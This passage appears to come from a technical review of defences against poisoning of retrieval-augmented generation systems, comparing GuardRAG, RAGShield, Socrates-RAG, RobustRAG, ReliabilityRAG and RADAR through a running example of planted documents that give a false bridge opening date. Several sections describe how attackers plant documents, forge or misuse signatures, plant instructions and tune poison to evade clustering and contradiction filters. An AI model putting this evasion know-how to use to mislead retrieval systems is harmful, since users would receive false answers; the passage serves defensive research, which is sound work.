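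Another reply is that real attackers leave traces. Their documents may resemble one another more than honest ones do, or come from new websites. If a trace is nine times as common in planted groups as in honest ones, finding it multiplies the odds of an attack by nine. This is compatible with the argument from symmetry, which describes the limit that attackers approach as they get better at imitating honest publishers. An auditor who relies on a trace assumes that attackers have not yet reached that limit.

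### What independence is worth

Suppose three sources all answer yes to a yes-or-no question, each is right four times in five, and both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. If the sources are independent, each one multiplies the odds of yes by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so the odds become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%. If two of them copied the first, the copies add no evidence, and the odds are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Someone who mistook the copies for independent sources would underestimate the chance of error by a factor of 13.

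Copying is often partial. If the two copiers take 80% of their answers from the first source and research the rest, the odds are about 5 to 1. The copiers' own research adds some evidence, but the total is much closer to what one source would provide than to what three independent sources would.

Whether the auditor treats the documents as independent can change which date it accepts for the bridge. Suppose three planted documents give 1947, two genuine ones give 1931, and the auditor assumes that each document has an 80% chance of giving the right one of the two dates. If it treats all five as independent, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of 1947. If it knows that one party wrote the three planted documents, it counts them as a single source, and the odds become 4 to 1 in favour of 1931. The auditor only needs to know that the three documents have a common origin, not that they are false.

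### Copies betray themselves by their errors

Database researchers worked on this problem long before RAG. In *Integrating Conflicting Data*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009) tried to find true values when some sources copy from others without saying so. In their example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. One source is right about all five. Two others copied from a source with several mistakes, so a majority vote gives the wrong employer for three of the five researchers. Once the method discounts the two copiers, it gets four right. Giving more weight to accurate sources then settles the fifth.

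The method relies on shared errors, because two careful sources will rarely make the same mistake independently. Let ε be the share of a source's own answers that are wrong, n the number of possible wrong answers, and c the share of answers that a copier copies. Rearranging the formula of Dong and colleagues gives the factor by which each comparison changes the odds of copying:

| What the two sources do | Factor | With ε = 0.2, n = 50, c = 0.8 |
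|---|---|---|
| Give the same true answer | (1 − c) + c / (1 − ε) | 1.2 |
| Give the same false answer | (1 − c) + cn / ε | 200 |
| Give different answers | 1 − c | 0.2 |

One shared error is as much evidence of copying as 29 shared truths. A shared error raises the odds of copying less when the sources are unreliable, because unreliable sources agree by accident more often. In a worked example on state capitals, *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) compares two sources that are wrong 80% of the time, and one shared error multiplies the odds of copying by about 49.

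The method then gives each copier a reduced vote. A source that copies from one other source gets 1 − c of a vote, so an original and two copiers with c = 0.8 have 1.4 votes in total instead of three.

This idea is hard to use when auditing a single question, because the auditor must know which answers are errors. Suppose any two documents have a 10% chance of being dependent. If 1947 is false, the agreement between E and F raises their chance to 96%. If 1947 is true, their agreement raises it only to 12%, and the agreement among A, B and C becomes suspicious instead. Whichever date the auditor believes, the documents that give the other date can look copied.

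Dong and colleagues avoid this circularity by comparing sources on many items. They alternate between estimating which answers are true and which sources are copying, using each estimate to improve the other. But a website that an attacker set up for one question has no record to compare, unlike a newspaper. Splitting documents into claims helps a little, because E and F may share several unusual details besides the date, such as the name of a minister who supposedly cut the ribbon.

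A record also makes it possible to spot partial copiers. According to *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009), a source is more likely to be one if its accuracy on the items it shares with another source differs greatly from its accuracy on the rest. This test would apply to an attacker's website that is reliable except on a few targeted facts. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that the search for shared errors fails when sources copy from a good source, because there are few errors to share. The copies then look like independent confirmation.

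### GuardRAG and suspicious similarity

Cordon-MAS treats agreement as a sign of truth, whereas *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) treats very close agreement as a sign of attack. The defence retrieves ten documents instead of five and turns each into a vector. If two documents have a cosine similarity of 0.98 or more, it keeps only the higher-ranked one. It then groups similar documents and removes the most suspicious group.

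To decide how similar the members of a group must be, GuardRAG measures each document's distance to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances and sets the limit in the middle of the largest gap. If the limit comes out above 0.702, it forms no groups. Each remaining group gets a score:

suspicion = relevance to the question × log(size + 1) × compactness

GuardRAG can remove only groups of at least three documents. In the bridge example, the two planted documents, E and F, are too few to remove, and the only group of three that agrees is the honest one. If A, B and C are worded alike, GuardRAG could remove them and leave the model with E and F. Retrieving ten documents may change the groups, but Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that the method is weak when few planted documents are present.

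It works well when there are more. The tests used 100 questions from each of three datasets and counted an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the output. These are the results with PoisonedRAG's passages:

| Model, planted documents | Defence | HotpotQA | NQ | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 3 | None | 32% | 22% | 22% |
| GPT-4o, 3 | GuardRAG | 6% | 0% | 12% |
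| GPT-4o, 5 | None | 30% | 40% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, 5 | GuardRAG | 8% | 0% | 2% |
| Llama-2-13B, 5 | None | 77% | 80% | 87% |
| Llama-2-13B, 5 | GuardRAG | 6% | 2% | 8% |

With five planted documents, GuardRAG wrongly removed 3% to 10% of the clean ones. It succeeded because the planted documents were closer to one another than to the clean documents in 896 of 900 cases across three attacks and three datasets.

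An attacker who knows the defence can reduce this similarity. When Jiao and colleagues let an attacker use feedback from GuardRAG to choose five of fifteen documents, the attack success rate rose to 23%, compared with 77% without a defence. In a milder test, they split the five planted documents into two groups with different content, and only 6% of attacks succeeded. GuardRAG removes only one group of documents, yet it removed 99% of the planted ones, so it must nearly always have merged the two groups. The test therefore does not show how well GuardRAG works when the groups stay separate.

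GuardRAG can also remove honest sources that paraphrase one another, as news reports of the same event often do. Jiao and colleagues tested this with no attack under way. When they added near-identical copies of correct passages, accuracy stayed at 90%. When they added paraphrases instead, GuardRAG removed 36% of the clean documents and accuracy fell to 72%.

One GuardRAG case shows why similarity of subject is a poor substitute for agreement. When the model was asked which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in, five planted documents named the wrong county and four genuine ones named the right one. All nine were similar enough to form a single group, so GuardRAG removed them all and left only an advertisement for apartments. The model still gave the right county, presumably from its training. A claim-level audit would have separated the two answers, but it would still have needed a way to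 choose between them.

### RAGShield and signed documents

A cryptographic signature gives the auditor information that the text does not contain. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes that publishers sign government documents and that the system reject unsigned or forged ones before they enter the collection. Each source has a trust value, from 1.0 for laws and regulations to 0.1 for unknown sources, and the retriever multiplies a document's similarity to the question by that value. A page from an unknown source with a similarity of 0.9 would score 0.09, while an official page with a trust value of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.5 would score 0.40.

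Signatures can also show that documents share an origin. If E and F are signed with the same publisher's key, an auditor can count them as one source. This works only if someone verifies who holds each key, because otherwise an attacker could sign every document with a different key.

RAGShield adds content checks on new documents, since a dishonest employee can sign a false document with a genuine key. Patil tested the parts separately on 500 NQ passages, with 63 attack documents and 200 questions:

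| Attacker | No defence | Signatures only | Content checks only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without a signature | 13.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Outsider with a forged signature | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider with a valid signature | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider who adds fake supporting documents | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0% | 0% |

Signatures stopped every attack by outsiders but none by insiders. The content checks stopped every attack of either kind, which seems implausibly good. The main check is meant to flag new documents that contradict an authoritative one, but it only tests whether the two documents' similarity is between 0.55 and 0.92. Similarity in that range indicates that the documents cover related subjects, not that they contradict each other, so a document reporting a real change in the law could trigger the check as easily as one reporting a false change. Patil reports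 no false positives, but the checks skip documents already in the collection. If that included all the clean documents in the test, none of them could have been flagged.

The checks also depend on the existing collection being sound. Attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time when 5% of the collection was already poisoned, and 12.9% of the time when 10% to 20% was. When an insider changed a single number in each of 20 existing documents, 17.5% of attacks succeeded. Patil suggests storing a fingerprint of each document and regularly checking for changes.

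The paper also claims that if a share p of the collection carries valid signatures, an outsider's success rate falls to at most 1 − p of its former level. This does not follow if the system accepts any new unsigned documents. An attacker who targets one question needs only one document in the results, and signatures on 90% of the other documents may not prevent that.

The experiment used simulated signatures and no deployed language model, so its success rates are weak evidence of what answers users would receive. The larger obstacle is that most publishers do not sign anything. Patil notes that the US Government Publishing Office already signs Federal Register documents, but most other government documents have no such system, and signing is even less common on most of the web.

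### Socrates-RAG and the search for a deciding record

If the retrieved documents cannot settle a dispute, the system can look for others. Zhao, Zou and Liu (2026), in *Socrates-RAG*, have a language model list the competing answers and identify a fact that would decide between them. The system searches for that fact, uses what it finds to write a second query if necessary, and then answers or abstains. (This is a different team from the Zhao and colleagues who studied Tencent's search assistant.)

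For the bridge, the model might check the 1947 opening date by searching for the county's 1940 toll accounts, since a bridge that had not yet opened could not have collected tolls. Repeating the original question would mostly find more pages about the opening date, including any other copies the attacker had planted. Those copies match a query about toll accounts poorly, and as long as each scores lower than the accounts, even a thousand of them would not push the accounts out of the results.

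Zhao and colleagues tested this on 48 invented cases about fictional archives and vaults, so that the model could not answer from memory. Each case began with several planted pages that supported the same false answer, while the record that settled the question was elsewhere in the collection. They compared Socrates-RAG with a system that wrote ordinary search queries. Both systems used DeepSeek-V4-Flash and could make two searches that returned three documents each.

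| | Socrates-RAG | Ordinary queries |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, one search needed | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Correct, two searches needed | 21 of 24 | 14 of 24 |
| Correct, all cases | 45 of 48 | 38 of 48 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 1 |

The whole difference came from cases that needed two searches. Socrates-RAG usually found a record that named an archive or a rule, then used that name in its second query. The ordinary system tended to repeat broad terms and retrieve more planted pages. Socrates-RAG did better in eight cases and worse in one. A split this uneven would happen about 4% of the time if the two systems were equally good. Socrates-RAG also produced nearly twice as much text and took 60% longer.

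Searching again mattered more than how the system chose its queries. TrustRAG and RobustRAG, two defences that could not search, got none of the 48 cases right. They could not have, because the deciding record was not among their documents and the facts were fictional. TrustRAG abstained in half the cases, and RobustRAG gave a wrong answer in all of them.

The test also made the deciding record easy to trust. Socrates-RAG releases an answer only if it cites an official record, or a chain of records that leads to one, and the attacker had not forged any official records. If someone planted false toll accounts for 1940, the system would again have two sets of documents and no way to choose between them. The attacker also had not designed the poison to defeat this search strategy. Many real disputes may have no deciding record in the collection.

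### The assumption behind each remedy

Each remedy uses something beyond the agreement between claims, and fails when that is missing:

| Remedy | What it assumes | Effect on the two planted pages, E and F |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility check | The model already knows the fact, or at least that the claim is unlikely | None if the bridge is obscure |
| Removing near-duplicates | Copies keep almost the same wording | None if E and F are worded differently |
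| Removing a compact group | Planted documents are more alike than honest ones | None, because a group needs three members; A, B and C are at risk |
| Signatures | Attackers have no trusted key, and the collection was clean to begin with | Blocks both, unless an insider signed them |
| Searching for a deciding record | The record exists, the system can find it, and nobody has forged it | Exposes 1947 as false if the toll accounts turn up |

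Removing near-duplicates is the safest of these on clean questions, since it did not reduce accuracy in GuardRAG's test, but it catches only copies that have barely been reworded. Removing whole groups is riskier in an audit that also rewards support, because the removed documents may be the ones that confirm a true claim. An operator with a small, controlled collection could start with signatures. A further search is more practical on the open web, where few documents are signed. To limit the extra work, the system could search again only when the retrieved claims contradict one another, but it would then miss an attack in which every retrieved document gives 1947, because no contradiction would prompt the search.

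## Judging whole documents: RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG and RADAR

RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG and RADAR judge whole documents without splitting them into claims. Each has the model answer the question from one document at a time, compares the answers, and then accepts or discounts each document. This is less precise than a claim-level audit, but RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG come with proofs about how many planted documents they can withstand.

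### RobustRAG and the vote

In ordinary RAG, the model reads all the documents together, so a planted document can change how the model treats the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each document separately. If one of ten documents is planted, it can change only one of the ten answers.

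The guarantee comes from counting votes. Suppose the system retrieves ten documents about the bridge and the question offers a choice of dates. An attacker who inserts one document pushes out the lowest-ranked clean one, leaving nine. Five of these give 1931, two give 1937 and two give no date. The planted document can add one vote for 1937, but 1931 still wins five to three. In general, the winner is safe if its lead among the remaining clean documents is larger than the number of planted ones.

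With three planted documents, only seven honest ones remain. If four of those support 1931, one supports 1937 and two give no answer, 1931 leads by three votes. The attacker can use the three planted documents to tie the vote at four each, so 1931 is not guaranteed to win.

The argument holds even if the attacker knows the whole system, writes anything and places documents at any rank. It assumes that the number of planted documents is limited and that useful honest documents outnumber them. It also protects the winning answer whether or not it is true, so a misprint repeated in five newspapers would be protected too.

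Open questions are harder because "1931" and "the bridge opened in 1931" give the same answer in different words. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, counts how many documents produced each keyword, and drops those with low counts. The model then answers again from the remaining keywords, without seeing any documents. In the tests on short answers, a keyword needed a count of at least three, or at least one fifth of the number of documents that gave an answer, whichever was lower.

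This rule is weak when few documents answer the question. If five or fewer do, a keyword passes even if only one document contains it, so a planted "1947" reaches the final step. There it is listed alphabetically beside "1931", with nothing to show which had more votes. The rule removes a lone planted keyword only if at least five honest documents also answer. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) later found that only 31% of the search results for NQ questions contained the correct answer word for word. For RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news, the figure was 26%.

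An alternative version doesn't extract keywords. The model reads each document separately to predict the next token, and the method adds up each token's probabilities across the documents. Since no probability can exceed 1, one planted document can change the gap between the top two tokens' totals by at most 1.

Xiang and colleagues tested 100 questions per dataset (50 for biographies), with ten Google results each and one planted document. Certified accuracy is the share of questions that the system provably answers correctly whatever the planted document contains. These are the results for Llama-2-7B, with a simple vote for multiple choice and keywords for the rest:

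| Dataset | No attack, no defence | No attack, RobustRAG | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| NQ, short answers | 57% | 56% | 31% |

Against poisoned documents modelled on PoisonedRAG, RobustRAG cut the attack success rate from 76% to 11% on RealtimeQA and from 38% to 9% on NQ. Accuracy under this attack was 64% on RealtimeQA and 55% on NQ, far above the certified figures, which cover the worst document anyone could write. RobustRAG did less well on biographies, where its score without an attack fell from 72 to 62 out of 100, because a list of keywords preserves little of a long answer.

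The certificate also can't show a user whether a particular answer is safe. Computing it requires the clean documents and the correct answer, which a deployed system doesn't have, so it only describes performance on a benchmark.

### ReliabilityRAG and the largest set without contradictions

ReliabilityRAG passes whole documents to the final model, so it loses less information. It first discards documents from which the model cannot answer the question. An NLI classifier then compares the answers from the remaining documents in pairs, and the system links two documents if the probability of a contradiction is at least 0.5. It keeps the largest set of documents with no links between them (a maximum independent set). If several sets are equally large, it picks the one with the higher-ranked documents.

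Suppose the retriever ranks five documents in the order A, B, C, E, F. The first three give 1931 and the last two, both planted, give 1947. A perfect classifier links each of A, B and C to both E and F. Any set that mixes the two dates contains a link, so the largest set without one is A, B and C. The planted documents therefore never reach the model.

Now suppose the classifier also links B and C by mistake, perhaps because one describes the opening ceremony and the other the first traffic. The largest sets now have two documents each: A and B, A and C, and E and F. ReliabilityRAG picks A and B because they rank highest. But if the attacker had got E to the top of the search results, ReliabilityRAG would pick E and F, and the model would read only planted documents.

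Shen and colleagues prove that a perfect classifier would keep exactly the honest documents whenever fewer than half are planted. The proof assumes that honest documents never contradict one another and that planted documents always contradict honest ones.

ReliabilityRAG also proves that, even with an imperfect classifier, the chance of selecting a planted document shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows, provided that at most a fifth of them are planted and the classifier's error rates are low enough. But the conditions are strict. With 16 honest documents out of 20, one setting of the proof's constants allows the classifier to miss about a quarter of the real contradictions, but it may report false ones in fewer than 1.6% of honest pairs. With 160 out of 200, the limit on false contradictions falls to 0.16%, so the classifier would have to improve as the system retrieved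 more documents.

In simulations, the method tolerated more errors than this. Shen and colleagues generated 5,000 random graphs for each setting, with false contradictions in 5% of honest pairs and 20% or 40% of real contradictions missed. The chance of selecting a planted document stayed near zero with up to about three planted documents out of ten, or seven out of twenty.

The proof and the simulation both assume that the classifier's errors are independent, but an attacker can correlate them. The classifier rarely marks an answer that gives both the true and the false date as contradicting the true one, so such an answer may avoid every link at once. Shen and colleagues tried this with instructions planted in the top-ranked of 50 documents. The planted document entered the selected set for 72% of the questions, up from 61% with the ordinary attack. Accuracy did not fall, because the model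 usually chose the true answer when other documents supported it.

The main tests used ten documents and planted one. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini when the planted document contained false facts. The biography scores are out of 100:

| Dataset | Defence | No attack | Planted at rank 1 | Planted at rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, 100 questions | None | 77% | 45% | 55% |
| | RobustRAG | 71% | 67% | 68% |
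| | ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |
| NQ, 500 questions | None | 66.6% | 58.6% | 63.6% |
| | RobustRAG | 60.4% | 58.0% | 58.8% |
| | ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 64.2% | 65.8% |
| Biographies, 50 people | None | 81.0 | 75.2 | 72.9 |
| | RobustRAG | 61.2 | 60.9 | 64.8 |
| | ReliabilityRAG | 80.1 | 79.3 | 79.9 |

RobustRAG was no better than no defence on NQ, even under attack, because its usual loss of accuracy was about as large as the damage from the poison. ReliabilityRAG lost almost no accuracy on clean questions, but it could still have rejected many clean documents, since losing some does little harm when others contain the same answer. Another filter based on contradictions rejected 42% of clean documents in Kumar and Sahaym's tests.

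In another test with Mistral-7B, Shen and colleagues planted instructions in four of ten documents. ReliabilityRAG answered about 52% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly, and RobustRAG about 26%. They had replaced irrelevant search results with paraphrases of relevant ones, so all six unpoisoned documents contained the answer. Ordinary search results would have given the correct answer fewer votes.

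### RADAR and the minimum cut

ReliabilityRAG checks every possible set of documents when there are only a few, but the number of sets grows from 1,024 for 10 documents to about a million for 20 and about 10¹⁵ for 50. For 50 documents, it instead draws 20 random samples of two documents each, favouring higher-ranked ones, and compares the answers from those samples. RADAR avoids sampling by restating the task as a problem that a computer can solve exactly in much less time.

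*RADAR* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reduces each document to an "atomic answer", a short statement of what that document alone implies about the question. (This is a different team from the Chen and colleagues who built TRACE.) An NLI classifier measures how strongly each pair of answers agree and how strongly they contradict each other. RADAR also gives each document a centrality score, which is high if its answer agrees with those of other central documents.

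RADAR then chooses which documents to keep by minimising the sum of three costs:

- for each rejected document, its centrality times a factor that is higher for better-ranked documents;
- for each kept document, how strongly the others contradict it, with central documents counting more;
- for each pair with one document kept and the other rejected, how strongly the two agree.

In the bridge example, let the agreement between matching dates and the contradiction between different dates both be 1. A, B and C then have a centrality of 1, and E and F have 0. The costs of some possible choices are:

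| Documents kept | Cost |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 |
| All five | 2.00 |
| None | 2.04 |
| A, B | 2.55 |
| E, F | 4.04 |

RADAR chooses which documents to keep by treating them as points in a network between two terminals, "keep" and "reject". Each link's strength equals a penalty, and the minimum cut is the set of links that separates the terminals when removed and has the lowest total strength. Chen and colleagues prove that this cut minimizes the total penalty.

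That proof concerns the calculation and does not establish how many planted documents RADAR can withstand. If three planted documents gave 1947 and only two others gave 1931, the centralities would swap, and keeping the planted documents would incur no penalty.

Like a claim, an atomic answer is short enough for an NLI classifier to compare and leaves out the persuasive wording around a fact. But each document yields only one atomic answer, the question determines which fact it contains, and RADAR keeps or rejects the whole document based on that answer. ReliabilityRAG's separate answers serve the same purpose, but when RADAR runs repeatedly over time, it gives the final model only the atomic answers, not the documents.

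RADAR's other addition is a memory for questions whose answers change, such as the current toll on the bridge. The previous answer joins the network as an extra point. Its link to "keep" combines π, how well documents supported it last time, with L, how well the new ones do:

strength = πL / (πL + (1 − π)(1 − L))

If both are 0.8, the strength is 0.94. If support in the new documents drops to 0.2, the strength drops to 0.5. A similar formula measures how strongly the new documents contradict the old answer. The memory can therefore help the system withstand a brief attack, but a false answer that wins once would also have an advantage the next time.

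On RealtimeQA with DeepSeek, RADAR did about as well as ReliabilityRAG when one document out of ten was planted, and better with one out of 50. These are the results with the planted document at rank 1:

| Defence | Accuracy, 1 of 10 | Attack success, 1 of 10 | Accuracy, 1 of 50 | Attack success, 1 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 57% | 44% | 53% |
| RobustRAG | 62% | 13% | 67% | 20% |
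| ReliabilityRAG | 70% | 14% | 64% | 19% |
| RADAR | 70% | 11% | 71% | 7% |

It was less successful on TriviaQA, where 32% of attacks still worked with one planted document out of ten. On NQ, RADAR's accuracy was 62.0%, slightly below ReliabilityRAG's 64.8%.

Chen and colleagues also built a set of 500 questions whose answers change over time. With false documents at the top rank of 50, RADAR answered 63.6% correctly, compared with 53.9% for ReliabilityRAG and 45.0% for RobustRAG. The other two also received all the documents from earlier dates, including outdated ones, so the comparison partly measures how well each system handles old evidence. A different set-up gave the competing systems only the previous answer. With no attack, InstructRAG, which has the model explain which documents are useful, reached 83.1% in that set-up, compared with RADAR's 74.0%.

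RADAR is slow when the model reads documents one after another. It took 21 seconds for ten documents and 87 seconds for fifty, compared with 2 seconds for ordinary RAG. Generating the atomic answers took nearly all of this time. ReliabilityRAG took 0.6 seconds for ten documents when Shen and colleagues ran the separate answers as a batch on a local model.

### One false statement among nine true ones

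A document need not be entirely true or false. Suppose each of five documents contains ten statements about the bridge. Documents A to D are correct. Document E has nine true statements, including the designer's name, but gives the opening year as 1947. What happens to E depends on the question:

| Method | "When did the bridge open?" | "Who designed the bridge?" |
|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG, simple vote | 1931 wins by four to one | E votes for the right name, and its false date plays no part |
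| ReliabilityRAG | Rejects E with all ten statements | Keeps E, so the final model also reads the false date |
| RADAR, single question | Same as ReliabilityRAG | Same as ReliabilityRAG |
| RADAR, over time | Rejects E's atomic answer | Passes on only the designer's name |
| Claim-level audit | Can reject the date and keep the other nine | Passes the date if it has no influence on this answer |

For a short question, losing the nine true statements usually does no harm, since the answer needs only the date. The loss matters when the question asks for several facts. If a user asks for both the date and the designer, and only E names the designer, rejecting E loses half the answer.

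But a claim-level audit might lose it too, because the name is decisive and unconfirmed. The audit can save a true statement that other documents confirm, but those documents could have supplied it anyway. It mostly adds unconfirmed details that have too little influence to reach the threshold. These can be valuable in a long answer, but the gain is smaller than "nine statements out of ten" suggests.

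Long answers also make whole-document methods less reliable. If the question is "What is the history of the bridge?", E's answer may contain all ten statements, and the NLI classifier has to compare one paragraph with another. It may reject E's whole answer because of one wrong date, or miss the wrong date because the other statements agree. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that current classifiers may perform poorly on such comparisons. Their attacks replaced the entire text of a document, so their results do not show which mistake is more common.

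A claim-level audit needs many more judgements than whole-document methods. For five documents, those methods generate five separate answers and a final one, and ReliabilityRAG and RADAR also compare ten pairs. The same documents contain 50 claims, so an audit would need to filter about a thousand pairs and generate 51 answers to measure influence. Each extra judgement could also discard a true statement.

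### Guarantees for documents and for claims

RobustRAG's guarantee works because each document has one vote. Counting claims removes this limit, since an attacker can put many claims in one document. A claim-level system could restore the limit by letting each document support a given fact only once, much as RobustRAG counts each keyword once per document. If the extractor also read each document separately, one planted document could add at most one vote to any fact, and the same counting argument would apply. The proof would still have to allow for mistakes in extracting claims and deciding which of them agree.

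Adding influence to the score makes a guarantee harder to give. The model measures influence by answering from all the evidence together, so a planted document can change the influence of every other claim. A true claim with enough supporters still stays below the threshold, however much influence the attacker gives it. But a planted claim is not guaranteed to score above the threshold, because a second copy can hide its influence.

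RobustRAG has a worst-case proof, while the evidence for Cordon-MAS, MIRAGE and ArbGraph comes from experiments. RobustRAG's guarantee covers even attacks that nobody has thought of yet, provided the attacker plants no more documents than the proof allows for. Conformal thresholds also provide a guarantee for claims, but only if new cases resemble those in the calibration set.

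## What is lost when documents are cut into claims

A claim-level audit can score only what its extractor takes from the documents. If the extractor drops a condition, a date or a whole document, neither the auditor nor the writing model receives it. Some of these losses accidentally protect the system, but others make accurate evidence support a false claim.

### Documents that yield no claims

Claim extraction removed most of the planted documents in the Cordon-MAS tests before the audit began. The system retrieved an average of 151 planted documents per dataset, and Yu and colleagues report that only 42 of them (28%) yielded claims. The auditor then rejected about 35 of the 42. Extraction therefore removed 109, about three times as many as the audit. The true share of documents that yielded claims may be even lower, because the figure of 42 appears to count claims, and one document can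 yield several.

Some claims were left out intentionally, since the extractor takes only those relevant to the question. But Yu and colleagues acknowledge that others may be missing because extraction failed, which would lower the attack success rate without the audit having caught the planted claims. A better extractor would find more true claims and more planted ones, so an operator who upgraded the extracting model could make attacks more successful without changing the audit.

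A test without the auditor gives a rough idea of how much protection extraction provides by itself:

| Dataset | Planted documents retrieved | Planted claims extracted | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Cordon-MAS without its auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 238 | 40 | 62% | 54% |
| FiQA | 134 | 33 | 18% | 56% |
| NQ | 121 | 30 | 8% | 26% |
| MS-MARCO | 42 | 5 | 21% | 28% |
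| HotpotQA | 218 | 102 | 29% | 43% |

On four of the five datasets, attacks worked more often when the writing model received unaudited claims than when an undefended model read the documents. The counts and success rates probably come from different runs, because five planted claims on MS-MARCO could affect at most five questions, but a 28% success rate on 43 questions means 12 were affected. Still, the figures give no sign that splitting documents into claims without auditing them is a defence.

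One possible reason is that Cordon-MAS doesn't let the writing model use its own knowledge. In an MS-MARCO example, a planted document placed tracheids, the water-carrying cells of plants, in the wrong tissue. The undefended model still gave the correct tissue, xylem, and Yu and colleagues attribute this to what it had learned in training. Cordon-MAS rejected the planted claim but answered only that tracheids are part of the plant body and transport water and minerals, which is true but doesn't name the tissue.

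The yield from clean documents matters just as much, but Yu and colleagues do not report it. Suppose it were also 28%, and the retriever returned four clean documents that gave the date of the bridge. If each document yielded its claim independently, the auditor would receive no true claim about the date 27% of the time and only one 42% of the time. So in 69% of cases, no true claim would have another to support it, even though four documents agreed. Documents that answer the question directly probably have a higher yield, but without a measurement we can't tell how often low support is due only to the extractor missing claims.

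### Conditions, dates and hedges

A claim card in Cordon-MAS has no separate field for a condition, a date or the person who made the statement. Its confidence value is the extractor's rating of its own work and doesn't show how sure the document's author was.

In an example from Yu and colleagues, a sentence says that research shows the herb coltsfoot supports sleep, and the card records only that coltsfoot supports sleep. This omission is deliberate, but the same step could also drop "in one trial of twelve people" from an honest sentence.

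These invented examples show how a true sentence can produce a false or misleading card:

| Sentence | Card | What was lost |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened to pedestrians in 1929 and to road traffic in 1931. | bridge, opened in, 1929 | The condition "to pedestrians" |
| Some guidebooks wrongly give 1947 as the year the bridge opened. | bridge, opened in, 1947 | The word "wrongly" |
| In 1940 the bridge was the longest in the county. | bridge, is, longest in the county | The date |
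| The county may raise the toll to £2. | toll, is, £2 | The word "may" |

The second row shows the most dangerous case. If the county record contained that sentence, its card would agree with the planted document's card, and an honest correction would help the attacker as much as a second planted document would.

A careful extractor may avoid this by keeping the condition, since dropping it can make the claim false. The extractor's prompt in Cordon-MAS asks it to copy the document's wording where possible, so it could write "1931 to road traffic" as the object. But the claim would then lose its support, because "1931" and "1931 to road traffic" share only one word out of four, too few for Cordon-MAS to count them as agreeing.

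The matching rule also ignores some differences in strength. It treats "reduces" and "blocks" as synonyms, so it would count a document saying that a coating reduces rust as support for the claim that the coating blocks rust.

MIRAGE treats each sentence as a separate claim, so a claim keeps any qualification in the same sentence but loses one in the next. Pronouns are also left unresolved. Suppose a page about the town hall contains the sentence "It opened in 1947". Three of its four words also occur in "the bridge opened in 1947", so the pair passes MIRAGE's filter for shared words. The NLI classifier then compares the two sentences with nothing to indicate that "it" means the town hall, and may count the first as support for the second. A language model could rewrite each sentence to make sense alone, but this extra step could introduce mistakes.

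### Facts that need another document

Suppose a user asks how old the bridge's designer was when it opened. The encyclopaedia names the designer, Ada Holm, and gives the opening date. A separate biography gives her year of birth but doesn't mention the bridge. A model that reads both can subtract one year from the other. An extractor that reads only the biography can't connect Holm to the question about the bridge, so it may drop her year of birth. The gate would then find too little evidence and refuse to answer.

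Yu and colleagues explain the 40% answer rate on HotpotQA this way. The explanation is plausible, but the test doesn't isolate it. The rate on NQ, where most questions need one fact, was only ten points higher, and with about 50 questions per dataset, that difference could easily be chance. A better test would give the same extractor the documents separately and then together.

Extraction may favour the attacker on questions that need several linked facts, because the true answer is spread over several documents, while a single planted document can state the whole false answer. HotpotQA, which is made up of such questions, had the highest yield of planted claims, at 47%, compared with 17% on SciFact.

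Yu and colleagues suggest extracting evidence from pairs of documents, which means 45 pairs for ten documents. Holm's age at the opening would then come from two sources, but neither confirms the other, and the age is wrong if either source is wrong. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right only 64% of the time. An auditor that counted them as two supporters would overrate a claim that is less reliable than either source alone.

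### True statements that mislead together

A document can mislead without containing a false statement. Suppose one reports that Holm's bridge opened in 1931, that inspectors found cracks in 1932 and that Holm left the country the same year. All three statements are true, but together they suggest that she fled after building an unsafe bridge. The document omits that the cracks were only in the paint and that she left for a new job.

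If other documents confirm each statement, every claim will have a low risk score, and no reasonable threshold will reject any of them. Looking for contradictions would not help either. "The cracks were only in the paint" does not contradict "inspectors found cracks", so an NLI classifier should label the pair neutral. The search for counter-evidence in *MIRAGE* has the same limit, and the paper acknowledges that the method can miss misinformation based on omission.

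About a quarter of the rewritten passages in the MIRAGE tests, 3,793 in all, were meant to mislead through selection and framing, but Eletter and colleagues do not report separate results for them. Since every rewrite also had to change a fact, the tests do not show how well MIRAGE handles a misleading document in which every statement is true.

Splitting the text may help a little when the misleading impression comes from the order of the statements. If a writing model receives the cracks and Holm's departure as separate claims, it may not connect them. But it still lacks the facts that the document omitted. To find those, an audit would have to search for other facts about the same events, even when nothing in the retrieved documents looks suspicious.

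### The split-knowledge probe

A planted statement may also be harmless until the model combines it with a true one, as when a false date for the town hall led to a false date for the bridge. Dahal and Xiong call their test of this kind of attack a split-knowledge probe.

One experiment used 311 HotpotQA questions and paired each with a planted passage meant to be harmless on its own. The model answered each question with both the planted passage and the relevant true one, with only one of them, and with neither. The other retrieved passages stayed the same. In a strict case, the attacker's answer appeared only when the model had both passages.

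| Retriever and model | Attacker's answer appeared | Planted passage was enough alone | Strict cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, Llama-3-8B | 27 of 311 | 17 | 7 |
| BGE, Llama-3-8B | 18 of 311 | 12 | 2 |
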